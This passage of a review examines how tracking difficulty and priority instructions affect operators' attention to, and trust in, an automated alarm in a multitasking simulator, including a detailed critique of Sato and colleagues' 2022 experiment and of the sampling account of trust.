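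In an older experiment that Sato discusses, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) asked participants to supervise automation in three monitoring tasks. Participants trusted highly reliable automation more and monitored it poorly, particularly in the more demanding tasks. This seems to contradict the Old Dominion results, but the highly reliable automation was 98% or 99.7% reliable, compared with 87% for the less reliable version, and the demands came from the monitoring itself, not from a separate manual task. When automation almost never fails, an operator who looks away misses very few mistakes, so a harder manual task might do little to reduce trust. The Old Dominion experiments cannot test this because their alarm was always 70% reliable.

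## Task priority: how instructions redirect effort between tasks

When the tracking task gets harder, participants in the simulator usually spend more of the session looking at it. They may do so only because the target needs more correction, or they may also have decided that steering matters more than the gauges. An experimenter who changes only the difficulty cannot tell which. Kimchi (1982) explains that in two-task experiments generally, an apparent effect of a task's demands may partly be an effect of how people choose to divide their effort. Several researchers had therefore suggested varying both a task's difficulty and the emphasis placed on it.

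Priority instructions redirect effort between tasks only if participants follow them. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether participants do, and the form of the instruction seems to matter.

### Priority and other reasons to attend to a task

A task's priority is how much the operator, or whoever instructs the operator, values doing it well compared with the operator's other tasks. The operator and the instructor can disagree about a task's priority. In aviation, keeping the aircraft from stalling has a higher priority than talking to air traffic control.

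Operators do not always attend to the task with the highest priority. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, give the example of airline pilots who became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear failure that they stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades. The pilots almost certainly knew that staying in the air mattered more than the landing gear.

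A salient task is one that calls attention to itself. A radio message in the simulator is salient because participants hear it wherever they are looking, even if the experimenter has told them messages are unimportant. A task can also attract attention because it is urgent, meaning that little time is left to do it. A slowly emptying fuel tank isn't salient, but it becomes more urgent as the level falls.

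Difficulty is how much effort a task demands, and a harder task can draw more attention even if the participant doesn't consider it more important. Suppose a participant wants to keep a drifting target within a certain distance of the centre, and can look away for two seconds before it drifts too far. If the target drifts twice as fast, the participant can look away for only one second, so they have to look back more often to maintain the same standard.

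The same distinction appears in SEEV, an older model of eye movements named for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Expectancy is how likely a display is to show something new, and value is how important that information is. A faster target raises the tracking display's expectancy but not its value.

In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, Zabala (2020) measured this extra looking. Twenty-seven students did all four simulator tasks for ten minutes with easy tracking and ten minutes with difficult tracking. They looked at the tracking display for an average of 217 seconds (36% of the time) when tracking was easy and 263 seconds (44%) when it was difficult. Their average tracking error still doubled, so the extra looking does not show that they had started trying to track more accurately.

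### A model of switching between tasks

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria developed the Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model to predict what people do when they have more tasks than they can manage at once. The model assumes that the operator can do only one task at a time and repeatedly either stays with that task or switches to another. The researchers based the model on 31 earlier experiments.

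The best-supported part of the model is people's tendency to stay with their current task. In 25 estimates from 15 studies, people stayed with the same task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 58% to 62%). Most of these experiments asked participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, which would mean switching half the time. Wickens and colleagues think that people switch less often because switching takes mental effort.

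The model needs a time between decisions, and the researchers suggest about 0.7 seconds, from an earlier flight-simulator study. An operator with a 40% chance of switching at each decision would spend an average of 1.75 seconds on a task. However, the corresponding 60% chance of staying comes mainly from short laboratory tasks and may not apply to someone steering a constantly moving target.

People are more likely to switch to a task if it is high-priority, interesting or salient, and less likely if it is difficult. They are also less willing to leave a task they are already doing if it is high-priority or interesting. Interest can outweigh priority, as when a driver becomes engrossed in a phone conversation and neglects the road.

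In 11 experiments, people chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points. For priority, interest and salience, the researchers could establish only the direction of the effect on task choice, not its size.

Only three of the studies tested priority. In Janssen and Brumby's study, people who had to steer a car and dial a phone number preferred steering by about two to one when the instructions emphasised driving. In Raby and Wickens's study, priority influenced how long pilots stayed with a task but not necessarily whether they switched to it. The third study found that priority had only a small influence on choices between the four tasks in the simulator.

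Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, give the original formula for the attractiveness of an alternative task, in which all four attributes have equal weight:

Attractiveness = *P* + *I* + *S* − *D*

Here *P* is priority, *I* is interest, *S* is salience and *D* is difficulty. Suppose an operator is busy with the tracking task when a red light comes on above the gauges and the fuel tanks also need adjusting. The operator rates both alternatives from 1 to 5 on each attribute, though these ratings are invented.

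| Alternative task | Priority | Interest | Salience | Difficulty | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Fuel tanks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fuel tanks, after an instruction to put them first | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

If the operator has a 40% chance of switching and chooses between the alternatives in proportion to their attractiveness, the chance of switching to the gauges is 27% and to the fuel tanks 13%. After the instruction, the chances are 23% and 17%. This is a simplification, because in the full model the attributes also affect the overall chance of switching.

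The fuel tanks now have the highest possible priority rating, but the gauges are still more attractive because they are easier and have a red light. Priority is only one of four terms, and the others can outweigh it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria mention a real case from three experiments with the same simulator, where participants favoured a salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

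### Why priority dropped out of the model

Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model on two simulated spacecraft tasks, moving a robotic arm and keeping the cabin's air system working. They analysed where 54 students directed their attention in eight conditions, which differed in how much automated help students had and whether the air system had developed a fault.

The students spent more time on a task when it was harder. For example, when the arm was on autopilot and the air system had a fault, they spent 73% of the time on the air system if a decision aid helped them diagnose it, and 83% when the aid unexpectedly failed.

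The researchers therefore changed the formula. They left out priority, which seemed to have little influence, and added difficulty instead of subtracting it:

Attractiveness = *I* + *S* + *D*

They suggest that people prefer easy tasks when choosing what to do next, but find difficult tasks harder to leave once they have started. A difficult task may require them to hold a lot in memory, which they would lose by switching.

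The new formula accounted for 96% of the variation in attention between the eight conditions, but the researchers had adjusted it to fit those same eight averages. They decided how to treat difficulty after seeing the results, and left out priority partly because including it had made some versions of the model fit worse. The formula still needs testing on new data.

The experiment also provides little evidence about priority instructions, because the researchers told all the students that the two tasks were equally important. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016) describe what appears to be the same experiment and another on the NASA simulator. They conclude that task priority does not influence how people allocate attention. Any support for that conclusion must come mainly from the simulator experiment.

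### Spoken instructions

The history of the simulator evidence is confusing. In *Workload overload modeling*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014) let participants switch freely between the four tasks, and recorded how often they switched and what they chose when two tasks needed attention at nearly the same time. They report in the abstract that priority determined whether participants spent longer on a task when it became harder. Gutzwiller's doctoral dissertation, *Switch choice in applied multi-task management* (2014), likewise reports that difficulty and priority influenced switching in the first of three experiments.

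The same researchers play this down in later papers. In the 2015 paper, they describe the influence of priority in the 2014 study as small, and in the robotic-arm paper they call the 2014 findings on priority negative. In the 2016 paper, they report a "lack of influence of task priority" in their simulator experiment. Zabala, who set out to repeat that experiment, treats it and the 2014 study as essentially the same work.

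These descriptions are compatible if priority affects how long people stay with a task but not which task they choose. Raby and Wickens had found this pattern in pilots. Citing the 2014 study as evidence that priority has no effect would still be wrong, because time spent on a task is a large part of what a priority instruction should change.

According to Zabala, Gutzwiller and Sitzman (2017) kept the difficulty of the tasks constant and told participants either to put one task first or to treat all four equally. The instructions did not change how often participants switched tasks or how long they spent on each one. Researchers have called this "priority neglect", meaning that overloaded people may stop using priority to decide what to do.

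In Zabala's experiment, one group was told to prioritise tracking while doing all the tasks as well as they could. The other group was told that all the tasks were equally important. Participants seem to have understood the instructions. The tracking-priority group's average priority rating for tracking was 1.0 before the instructions and 5.5 afterwards, while the other group's was 4.9 before and 2.3 afterwards.

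The instructions did not clearly change what participants did. The groups steered about equally well and switched to the tracking task about equally often. The average time spent looking at the tracking display differed between the groups by 38 seconds when tracking was easy and 29 seconds when it was difficult, but the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive (*p* = 0.235).

Those differences are not negligible, because making tracking harder changed looking time by only 46 seconds. Zabala had planned to test 80 people, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped recruitment at 27. Like the experiment on interruptions, the study compared two small groups, with 13 or 14 people in each, so it could easily have missed a useful effect of priority.

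The choice of priority task may also have mattered. Participants already looked at the tracking display more than any other, so many of them may not have had to change anything when instructed to favour tracking. An instruction to put the gauges or radio messages first would be a stronger test.

*Priority influences task selection decisions in multi-task management* (2024) reports such a test, again on the NASA simulator. The researchers made the conditions more urgent and prioritized either the radio task or the tracking task. When tasks conflicted, participants chose the priority task significantly more often, whichever of the two it was.

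This is good evidence against a general rule of priority neglect. One explanation is that an instruction matters most when the operator has to choose between tasks. An operator can deal with both a gauge fault and a radio message if they arrive a minute apart, so their priority makes little difference. But if they arrive together and both will soon expire, the operator has to decide which one to risk missing. Zabala cites an earlier theory by Freed that also predicts priority will matter more when several failures occur together or time is short.

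Zabala also hoped to analyse such conflicts, but the software could not start two events at exactly the same time. *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (2026) examines how priority and difficulty jointly affect switching when operators supervise tasks on several displays. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, extend the study of priority to people's reliance on explainable AI.

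### Targets and continuous feedback

A more explicit instruction had a much clearer effect in an older experiment. In *Different difficulty manipulations interact differently with task emphasis* (1982), Gopher, Brickner and Navon asked six right-handed men aged 19 to 25 to follow a moving target while typing letters. The researchers set a performance level to aim for and gave the men continuous feedback, rather than only telling them which task was more important.

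Changing the priorities greatly affected performance in both tasks. The researchers concluded that tracking and typing compete for the same mental resources, so people who put more effort into one have less for the other.

Gopher and colleagues also made the typing harder by increasing either its mental demands or the difficulty of the finger movements. Both changes made typing worse, but only the effect of the harder movements depended on which task had priority. The researchers took this as evidence that people have several kinds of mental resource rather than one general supply. Tracking and typing both require precise hand movements, so they may compete more for the resources that control movement than for those used to work out what to type.

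A numerical target removes an ambiguity in spoken instructions. Someone told to "put tracking first" does not know how much worse they may do on the other tasks. One participant might let the fuel tanks run dry while another gives tracking slightly more attention than before, and both could believe they are following the instruction. With a target, participants know how well they should track, and the researchers can check whether they did.

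Feedback also keeps operators aware of the priority instruction. Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues suggest that priority had little effect in their work because people experience a task's difficulty, interest and salience throughout a session, but hear about its priority only once, before they start. Operators with continuous feedback can see immediately when they are neglecting the priority task.

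However, the STOM model is about tasks that people cannot do at the same time, whereas Gopher's participants had to track and type together. Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues accept that priority matters when people do tasks concurrently. The Old Dominion simulator is in between, because participants can keep a hand on the joystick while they glance at the gauges, but cannot look closely at both displays at once.

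Six young men are also a very small sample, even for a large effect. Besides communicating priority, a display that constantly shows how well someone is tracking makes the tracking task more salient, so it could draw their attention even if they valued the task no more than before. Separating these effects would require giving some participants a target without feedback and others feedback without a target.

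Variable-priority training teaches people how to divide their attention. Trainees practise all the tasks in every session, but the trainer changes which task they should favour from one session to the next. They can then learn how much attention each task needs and what happens to the others when they give it more. In the simulator, for example, a trainee might put tracking first in one session and the gauges first in the next. The second session would give them more opportunity to see how the alarm behaves.

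For their 2022 experiment on trust, Sato and colleagues adapted Gopher's approach and gave participants explicit instructions about how well to perform the tracking task.

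## The experiment that varied task load and priority together

Sato and colleagues thought that participants in earlier experiments might have trusted the alarm less under high task load because they had begun to prioritise tracking and so saw less of the alarm. If so, telling participants not to favour tracking should prevent the loss of trust.

The researchers therefore expected high task load to lower trust among participants told to put tracking first, but not among those told to give it less weight. Instead, performance-based trust fell among participants told to give tracking less weight and did not change among those told to put it first.

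### How the researchers set priorities

The researchers recruited 40 undergraduates and analysed data from 34 of them, 27 women and 7 men with an average age of 21. They left out two people who got fewer than half of the monitoring events right, three because of problems with the eye tracker, and one who felt sick. This left 17 people in each group. Everyone did the tracking, monitoring and fuel-tank tasks at the same time, with the usual alarm that was 70% reliable.

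Excluding participants for poor monitoring is awkward in this design, because someone following an instruction to favour tracking might well neglect the gauges. Only two people were excluded for this reason, so it probably made little difference.

Sato and colleagues gave each participant a personal target to avoid the vagueness of spoken instructions, which Farmer et al. (2017) also criticise. Participants practised each task separately for a total of nine minutes and then did all three together for three minutes. The researchers used each participant's average tracking error in those three minutes as a baseline.

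The target was one standard deviation better than the baseline in the tracking-priority group and one standard deviation worse in the equal-priority group. For example, a participant whose error during practice averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 8, would have a target of 27 in the tracking-priority group and 43 in the equal-priority group.

Each participant worked at both levels of task load but received only one priority instruction, so the evidence on priority comes from comparing two small groups. In the master's thesis on the same data, Sato also checked whether block order mattered and found no evidence that it did for any measure.

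Participants had to do all the tasks with one hand, another detail that is in the thesis but not in the published paper. To answer a warning, they presumably had to let go of the joystick, use the mouse and return to the joystick while the target kept drifting. The alarm therefore interrupted the steering 40 times in each block.

### Trust fell in only one group

The scores for performance-based trust were as follows.

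| Group | Low task load | High task load | Change | Bayes factor for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-priority (17 people) | 45.53 | 40.41 | −5.12 | 16.64 |
| Tracking-priority (17 people) | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both groups together | 44.18 | 41.62 | −2.56 | 3.24 |

In the equal-priority group, trust fell by about one step on each of the five performance statements. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points for the fall, and a standard deviation of about 6 points for individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about one in five people in this group trusted the alarm more under high task load.

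The tracking-priority group's average trust score was exactly the same in both blocks, partly by coincidence. Individual scores varied about as much as in the other group, but the rises and falls cancelled out. The confidence interval for the average change runs from about −3 to +3 points, so high task load could still lower this group's trust by up to about 3 points on average. The Bayes factor of 1/4 is the strongest evidence of no change that this test can give with 17 people.

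The last row of the table corrects a mistake in both the thesis and the paper. Their sentence on the overall effect of task load reverses the two averages, giving 44.18 for high load and 41.62 for low, which would mean that trust rose with task load. The two low-load scores, 45.53 and 42.82, average 44.18, so that figure must belong to low load.

The interaction between task load and priority, which measures how differently task load affected the groups, was 5.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9. The Bayes factor for the interaction was 3.46.

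The tests of the overall effect of task load and of its interaction with priority produced the same *F* statistic, 6.50, because trust changed only in the equal-priority group. The overall effect is half of that group's 5.12-point fall and the interaction is the whole of it, so the two results do not count as separate findings. Sato and colleagues' claim to have replicated the earlier finding that high task load lowers performance-based trust is therefore true only of the equal-priority group.

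Process-based trust followed a different pattern, falling from 47.97 at low task load to 44.18 at high task load, with a Bayes factor of 22.86. It is unclear whether the instructions altered this fall, because the Bayes factor for an interaction was 1/2.61, which leans slightly against one but is inconclusive. In the abstract, Sato and colleagues describe task priority as "eliminating the adverse effect of task load" on trust. That claim holds for one subscale at most, and the results for process-based trust, which showed the best evidence of an adverse effect, do not support it.

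Purpose-based trust fell from 26.44 to 25.09. The evidence was inconclusive both for this fall (Bayes factor 1.22) and for an interaction (1.62). Sato concludes in the thesis that priority altered the effect of task load on performance-based trust but not on the other two kinds. The data do not justify ruling out an interaction for purpose-based trust, because they slightly favour one. Trust fell by about 4% of the subscale's range for purpose, 5% for performance and 7% for process, so the three subscales may differ less in how much task load affects them than in how precisely they measure that effect.

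The scores on the Jian checklist gave no clear result for task load (Bayes factor 1/1.10), priority (1/2.02) or the interaction (1/1.95).

### What participants looked at and how well they did

The instructions had large effects on behaviour. In the table below, the averages for each level of task load combine both groups, and those for each group combine both blocks.

| Measure | Low task load | High task load | Bayes factor | Equal-priority | Tracking-priority | Bayes factor |
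|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, tracking display | 32% | 46% | 68,500 | 27% | 51% | 467 |
| Dwell time, monitoring display | 13% | 11% | 15.2 | 14% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Dwell time, fuel-tank display | 45% | 36% | 7,300 | 50% | 31% | 53 |
| Tracking error | 25.0 | 45.1 | Over 100 trillion | 41.3 | 28.8 | 71 |
| Response time, true warnings | 2.83 s | 3.34 s | 8,970 | 2.42 s | 3.75 s | 3,040 |
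| Response time, false alarms | 3.09 s | 3.62 s | 64 | 2.48 s | 4.24 s | 430 |
| Errors on true warnings | 6% | 9% | 3.5 | 3% | 11% | 7.4 |

The two groups differed by 24 percentage points in how much they looked at the tracking display, more than the 14 points between low and high task load. In Zabala's experiment with spoken instructions, the groups differed by only about 5 or 6 points. Numerical targets may explain part of this contrast. Sato and colleagues also pushed their two groups in opposite directions, whereas Zabala compared an instruction to favour tracking with one to treat all the tasks equally. Pushing the groups in opposite directions would produce a larger difference even if numerical targets were no more effective than spoken instructions.

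The tracking-priority group steered much better but did worse on the monitoring task. They took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to a true warning and made errors on about 3 of the 28 true warnings in a block, compared with about 1 in the equal-priority group. Having to use one hand for both tasks may have contributed to the delay, since participants trying to keep the target centred had a reason to finish a correction before letting go of the joystick.

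Equal-priority participants looked at the fuel tanks for half of the session, but the evidence for a difference in fuel control between the groups was inconclusive for both tanks. There was modest evidence that task load made no difference to fuel control. The researchers measured only the average fuel level, which is a crude measure of control because a tank that swings between 1,500 and 3,500 units can have the same average as one that stays at 2,500.

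Reported workload rose from 66 to 77 as task load increased (Bayes factor 376). The evidence was inconclusive on whether workload differed between the groups and on whether the rise depended on the instructions. Sato and colleagues stress that trust in the tracking-priority group did not change even though workload increased. The instruction therefore probably did not keep trust steady simply by making the harder block feel easy.

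The eye movements are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the prediction. Tracking-priority participants looked at the monitoring display for about 120 seconds per block, compared with 168 for the equal-priority group, yet the two groups' average trust over the two blocks was almost identical (42.82 and 42.97). Participants also looked at the display less under high task load, but there was no sign that this reduction was larger in the equal-priority group, the only group whose performance-based trust fell. The Bayes factor for such an interaction was 1/2.96, just short of the researchers' threshold for substantial evidence against it.

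### What the instructions asked for

The name "equal-priority group" is misleading, and "low-tracking-priority group" would be more accurate. In the abstract, Sato and colleagues describe the group's instruction as one to "reduce tracking performance", which is not the same as giving three tasks equal weight. They set no targets for the gauges or the fuel tanks. The participants looked at the fuel tanks almost twice as long as at the tracking display, and more than three times as long as at the monitoring display.

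In the thesis abstract, Sato instead writes that this group was told to "maximize performance for all tasks". Following that instruction would mean tracking as well as possible, not aiming for a worse score than in practice. The method sections of both the thesis and the paper describe the worse-than-baseline target, so participants presumably received that instruction.

The size of the shift is also unclear. In their introduction, Sato and colleagues write that the participants of Gopher and colleagues, whose method they adapted, aimed to track 20% better or worse than their baseline. They then describe their own instructions as priority levels of 70% and 30%, where 70% means tracking better than in the worst 70% of one's own practice. But the targets they gave participants were one standard deviation from the baseline, a larger shift than those levels imply.

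If a participant's practice scores follow a bell curve, the 70% level is only about half a standard deviation better than average. A target one standard deviation better than average is at the 84% level, and a target one standard deviation worse is at the 16% level. For the participant with a baseline of 35 and a standard deviation of 8, a true 70% target would be about 31, but the method gives 27.

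Sato and colleagues also do not specify which scores they used to calculate the standard deviation. Tracking error varies more from second to second than from minute to minute, so shorter samples would give more extreme targets.

A more serious problem is that every target was easier to reach in the low-load block than in the high-load block. This happened because participants set their baselines with a tracking frequency of 0.09 Hz, halfway between the low-load (0.06 Hz) and high-load (0.12 Hz) frequencies.

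| Group | Low task load | High task load |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-priority | Much better than the target (Bayes factor 4,600) | Slightly worse than the target on average, but inconclusive (1.04) |
| Tracking-priority | Better than the target (8.43) | Much worse than the target (26,200) |

At low task load, equal-priority participants could easily beat their target and spend most of their time on other tasks. At high task load, even this lenient target took some effort. The tracking-priority group's target was demanding but achievable at low task load and out of reach at high task load. The difficulty of the tracking task and how realistic the target was therefore both changed between the blocks, and the change in how realistic the target was differed between the groups. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes on trust. A separate baseline for each level of task load would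 have kept each group's target about equally demanding at both levels.

The equal-priority group's result at high task load was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.04. Sato interprets it as a sign that these participants followed their instruction, but it is not evidence that they matched the target.

Navon and Gopher (1978) warned in *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in Terms of Resources* that people told to protect their performance on one task may still do worse on it as the task becomes harder. This happened in the tracking-priority group. They recommended testing people at several priorities for each level of difficulty and plotting the results as a curve, which shows how much performance on one task people must give up to do better on the other. An experiment with two priorities gives only two points on each curve.

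For technical reasons, Sato and colleagues also could not give participants the continuous feedback on their performance that Gopher's participants had. Participants saw the baseline and the target before the main session and then had to judge their tracking error by eye. They probably took the target as a general instruction to track better or worse than in practice. The researchers suggest that priority might have had a stronger effect with live feedback. The feedback would also have shown tracking-priority participants that they were failing under high task load, which might have affected their ratings in other ways.

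### Differences between the thesis and the paper

The trust scores and their test results are the same in the thesis and the paper, but other details differ. The thesis reports that the 40 people recruited included 27 women and had an average age of 21.54, while the paper reports 31 women and an average age of 21.05. Several statements in the thesis also contradict its own results or the published ones.

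In the discussion, Sato writes that the equal-priority group made more errors on true warnings, but the results section gives error rates of 3% for that group and 11% for the tracking-priority group. The thesis also reports that participants looked at the fuel tanks more under high task load (45%) than under low (36%), the reverse of the figures in the paper. The paper must be right, because the thesis figures for the three displays at high task load add up to 102% of the session.

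The most important contradiction is between the main finding and Sato's explanation of it. Equal-priority participants trusted the alarm less under high task load, but Sato proposes that they trusted it more because they could move their attention more freely between tasks. In the paper, Sato and colleagues correct the direction of the result but still attribute it to the mobility of attention. They had not predicted the result, and came up with this explanation afterwards.

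### Whether the tracking instruction protected trust

Sato and colleagues conclude that putting tracking first prevents high task load from lowering trust. That effect alone would explain why the tracking-priority group scored 2.4 points higher at high task load, but not why it scored 2.7 points lower at low task load. More than half of the interaction comes from the difference at low task load, where there was no loss of trust to prevent.

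The same numbers would fit other explanations. Concentrating on tracking may have limited how high trust rose in the easy block. Or the tracking instruction may have had no effect on trust, while permission to track badly made trust more sensitive to task load. The groups may also have differed by chance in how generously they rated the alarm. The published effect size implies that ratings in the equal-priority group had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the other group's ratings varied as much, a difference of 2 or 3 points between groups of 17 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers did not report a test of the difference between the groups within either block.

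A third group with no priority instruction would have helped to distinguish these accounts. The nearest substitute is Karpinsky's experiments, which gave no such instruction and found that trust fell under high task load. This slightly favours the idea that the tracking instruction kept trust from falling. But Karpinsky's participants had no fuel tanks to manage, so it isn't safe to treat them as the missing group.

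The interaction itself is also uncertain. Its Bayes factor of 3.46 would raise a starting probability of 50% to 78%, but 50% is generous for an effect that the researchers expected to go the other way. A starting probability of 20% would rise only to 46%. The researchers tested for an interaction in four trust scores (the three Chancey subscales and the Jian total) and found substantial evidence in one. Running several tests makes it more likely that at least one will pass the threshold by chance.

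Sato and colleagues suggest that training programmes could use priority instructions to control operators' trust and so prevent them from using automation too much or too little. The evidence is too weak to support this. In the thesis, Sato cautions that many of the effects are small and may have little practical significance, but the paper does not include this among its limitations. The tracking-priority participants also responded more slowly to warnings and made more errors. A training programme that copied their instruction might keep trust steady while making people worse at dealing with engine faults.

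All the participants were students who were new to the tasks. Sato points out that experts' trust may depend less on how they see an alarm perform in one session. Trained pilots also have established priorities, which a target for tracking error might not change as easily.

No one appears to have repeated the test of the interaction. In their later experiment on interruptions, Sato and colleagues again found lower trust with harder tracking, but they did not vary priority. Alami and colleagues used the closest design. They had 30 people control simulated drones with help from an AI system. Each person worked at three levels of workload, and the AI-assisted task had high priority in some conditions and low in others. This design avoids chance differences between groups, but the researchers measured how participants used the AI system and did not ask how much they trusted it.

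## Explanations of why load and priority change trust

Sato and colleagues designed the 2022 experiment to test one explanation of why busy operators trust an alarm less, and the results contradicted their prediction. The explanation could still be right, because it has several steps and the experiment tested some of them better than others. The rival explanations do not easily account for the results either.

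### The sampling account

Operators who are new to an alarm can judge it only from the part of its behaviour that they notice. The Old Dominion researchers explain the loss of trust as a shortage of such observations. Their explanation, the sampling account, has four premises:

1. A harder manual task draws attention away from the alarm.
2. The operator therefore sees less of what the alarm does.
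3. With less information, the operator misjudges how often the alarm is right.
4. This misjudgement lowers the operator's trust.

Sato and colleagues treated a shift in priority towards tracking as one possible reason for the first premise.

The first premise has the best support, although the effect is small. In the 2022 experiment, high task load reduced the time participants spent looking at the monitoring display by about 24 seconds over 20 minutes. In the 2019 experiment, load made no clear difference to viewing time.

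The second premise is weaker. The alarm never missed a fault, so all its mistakes were false warnings, and participants had to answer every warning. Even under high task load, they looked at the monitoring display for about 132 seconds per block, or 3.3 seconds for each of the 40 warnings. High load added less than one error per block on true warnings, and there was modest evidence that load did not affect errors on false warnings (Bayes factor 1/3.37). Busy participants therefore probably saw nearly as many of the alarm's mistakes as less busy ones.

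Other research suggests false alarms are hard to overlook. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

The best defence of the second premise is that busy participants saw less of the alarm's correct behaviour. Someone who checks the gauges while the box is green will always find that the alarm is right. Suppose an operator sees all 40 warnings, of which 28 are true, and also checks the gauges 40 times while the box is green. The alarm has then been right on 68 of 80 occasions, or 85%. If a harder tracking task leaves time for only 20 checks, the operator still sees all 12 false alarms, but the alarm has been right on 48 of 60 occasions, or 80%.

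This defence is an inference from the experiment's design, and Sato and colleagues do not make it. It leads to a testable prediction. If an alarm missed faults but never gave a false warning, checks between warnings would reveal its mistakes. A harder tracking task should then raise trust, because the operator would check less often and discover fewer mistakes.

Existing results do not directly test this prediction about how task load changes trust in each kind of alarm, because they compare trust between the two kinds. Karpinsky and colleagues found no difference in trust between misses and false alarms, and Yamani reports the same from a later experiment with a planning task.

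### Why less information would lower trust

The third premise does not explain why operators would underestimate the alarm's reliability. An operator who sees a random half of the warnings will be less certain how reliable the alarm is, but is as likely to overestimate its reliability as to underestimate it.

Whether seeing fewer warnings raises or lowers trust could depend on what operators expect at the start. Suppose an operator expects 50% of warnings to be true, as firmly as if they had already seen 5 true warnings out of 10. After 40 more warnings, 28 of them true, they would estimate 33 out of 50, or 66%. If they saw only 20 more, 14 of them true, they would estimate 19 out of 30, or 63%, so seeing fewer warnings keeps their estimate lower. An operator who starts by expecting 90%, just as firmly, would estimate 74% after 40 warnings and 77% after 20, so seeing fewer keeps their estimate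 higher.

The sampling account therefore works best if people start out sceptical. In the 2025 experiment by Sato and colleagues, performance-based trust rose over three sessions, which fits a sceptical start. But in the planning task that Yamani describes, trust grew only when the automation was perfect. The two tasks are quite different, and neither result shows what participants expected of the alarm in 2022.

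The sampling account depends on participants having misjudged how many warnings were true. Without their own estimates of that number, this is an assumption, and the fall in trust is not independent evidence for it. The fourth premise is plausible, since people do give lower ratings to less reliable automation, but it matters only if participants made that misjudgement.

### Evidence from eye movements

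Another difficulty is that the tracking-priority group looked at the monitoring display less than the equal-priority group but, on average, trusted the alarm about as much.

However, this comparison is too imprecise to refute the account. High task load reduced dwell time by 2 percentage points and trust by 2.6 points. At that rate, the 4-point difference in dwell time between the groups would produce a difference in trust of about 5 points, which is within the comparison's margin of error of about 9 points.

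The changes within each group are more of a problem for the sampling account. Performance-based trust fell only in the equal-priority group, but there is no sign that dwell time fell more in that group than in the tracking-priority group. The tracking-priority group's confidence interval still allows a fall in trust of up to about 3 points, so the difference between the groups could be mostly chance. However, defending the sampling account this way would leave the effect of priority unexplained.

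In the sampling account, task load changes attention, and attention then changes trust. Karpinsky and colleagues instead tested trust as the mediator in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018), so their mixed mediation result is weaker evidence against this account than it seems. A proper test would treat attention as the mediator, and Sato and colleagues did not report one for the 2022 data.

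The correlation between trust and looking also seems to conflict with the idea that people trust the alarm less because they see less of it, which might lead one to expect that those who look least trust it least. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that participants with higher performance-based trust looked at the monitoring display less. Process-based and purpose-based trust had no such link.

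But differences between people can hide what happens to each person. In this invented example, higher task load makes each of two operators trust the automation less and look less.

| Operator | Task load | Trust score | Time looking at the monitoring display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 50 | 10% |
| A | High | 47 | 8% |
| B | Low | 40 | 16% |
| B | High | 37 | 14% |

Operator A trusts the alarm more than operator B and looks at it less, perhaps because A sees little need to check it. But when the task gets harder, each operator trusts the alarm less and looks at it less. The pooled correlation is therefore compatible with the sampling account but does not support it.

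In the 2025 experiment, participants looked at the monitoring display less over time as their trust rose. This is consistent with the sampling account, because by the third session participants had seen more of the alarm in total, even if they looked at it less often. But it is equally possible that they looked less because they had come to trust the alarm.

Some driving research supports that second possibility. In the experiment in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust in the automation scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while those with high trust spent more time watching videos. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* reports that, among 34 people in a simulated automated car, those with higher trust looked more at displays inside the car, especially a tablet. This may be consistent with the first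 result, because drivers who trust the car may feel able to look away from the road, and looking at a tablet isn't necessarily a way of checking the automation.

Trust does not always predict how well people monitor automation. The 96 people who supervised three automated displays divided their attention about equally among them, although the displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), a study with the NASA simulator, participants monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, but their trust seemed to have little influence on their monitoring.

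The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that glances are informative only when trust in the automation is relevant to them, and that measures based on the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results. In the 2022 experiment, participants had to click on the boxes and gauges with a mouse, so they sometimes looked at the monitoring display for reasons unrelated to trust.

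### Looking without attending

Even a perfect record of eye movements would not show what operators take in. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the monitoring display on the tracking display so that participants could see the gauges without looking away from the target. Participants still missed automation failures, so where they were looking cannot fully explain the misses.

Sato describes a similar result with pilots. Fischer and colleagues (1980) compared a conventional instrument panel with a head-up display, which projects flight symbols onto the pilot's view outside. With the head-up display, pilots took longer to notice an obstruction on the runway, and a few never noticed it. Fischer and colleagues thought the constantly changing symbols held the pilots' attention. Sato calls this attentional tunnelling, or staying with one task longer than it requires.

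Both experiments are about noticing events, so applying them to trust is an inference. They do suggest that an operator could look at every warning and still learn little about the alarm. If so, the sampling account would need to cover attention in general, and dwell time would be a poor test of it because it measures only how long operators look.

### Limited capacity and fixed attention

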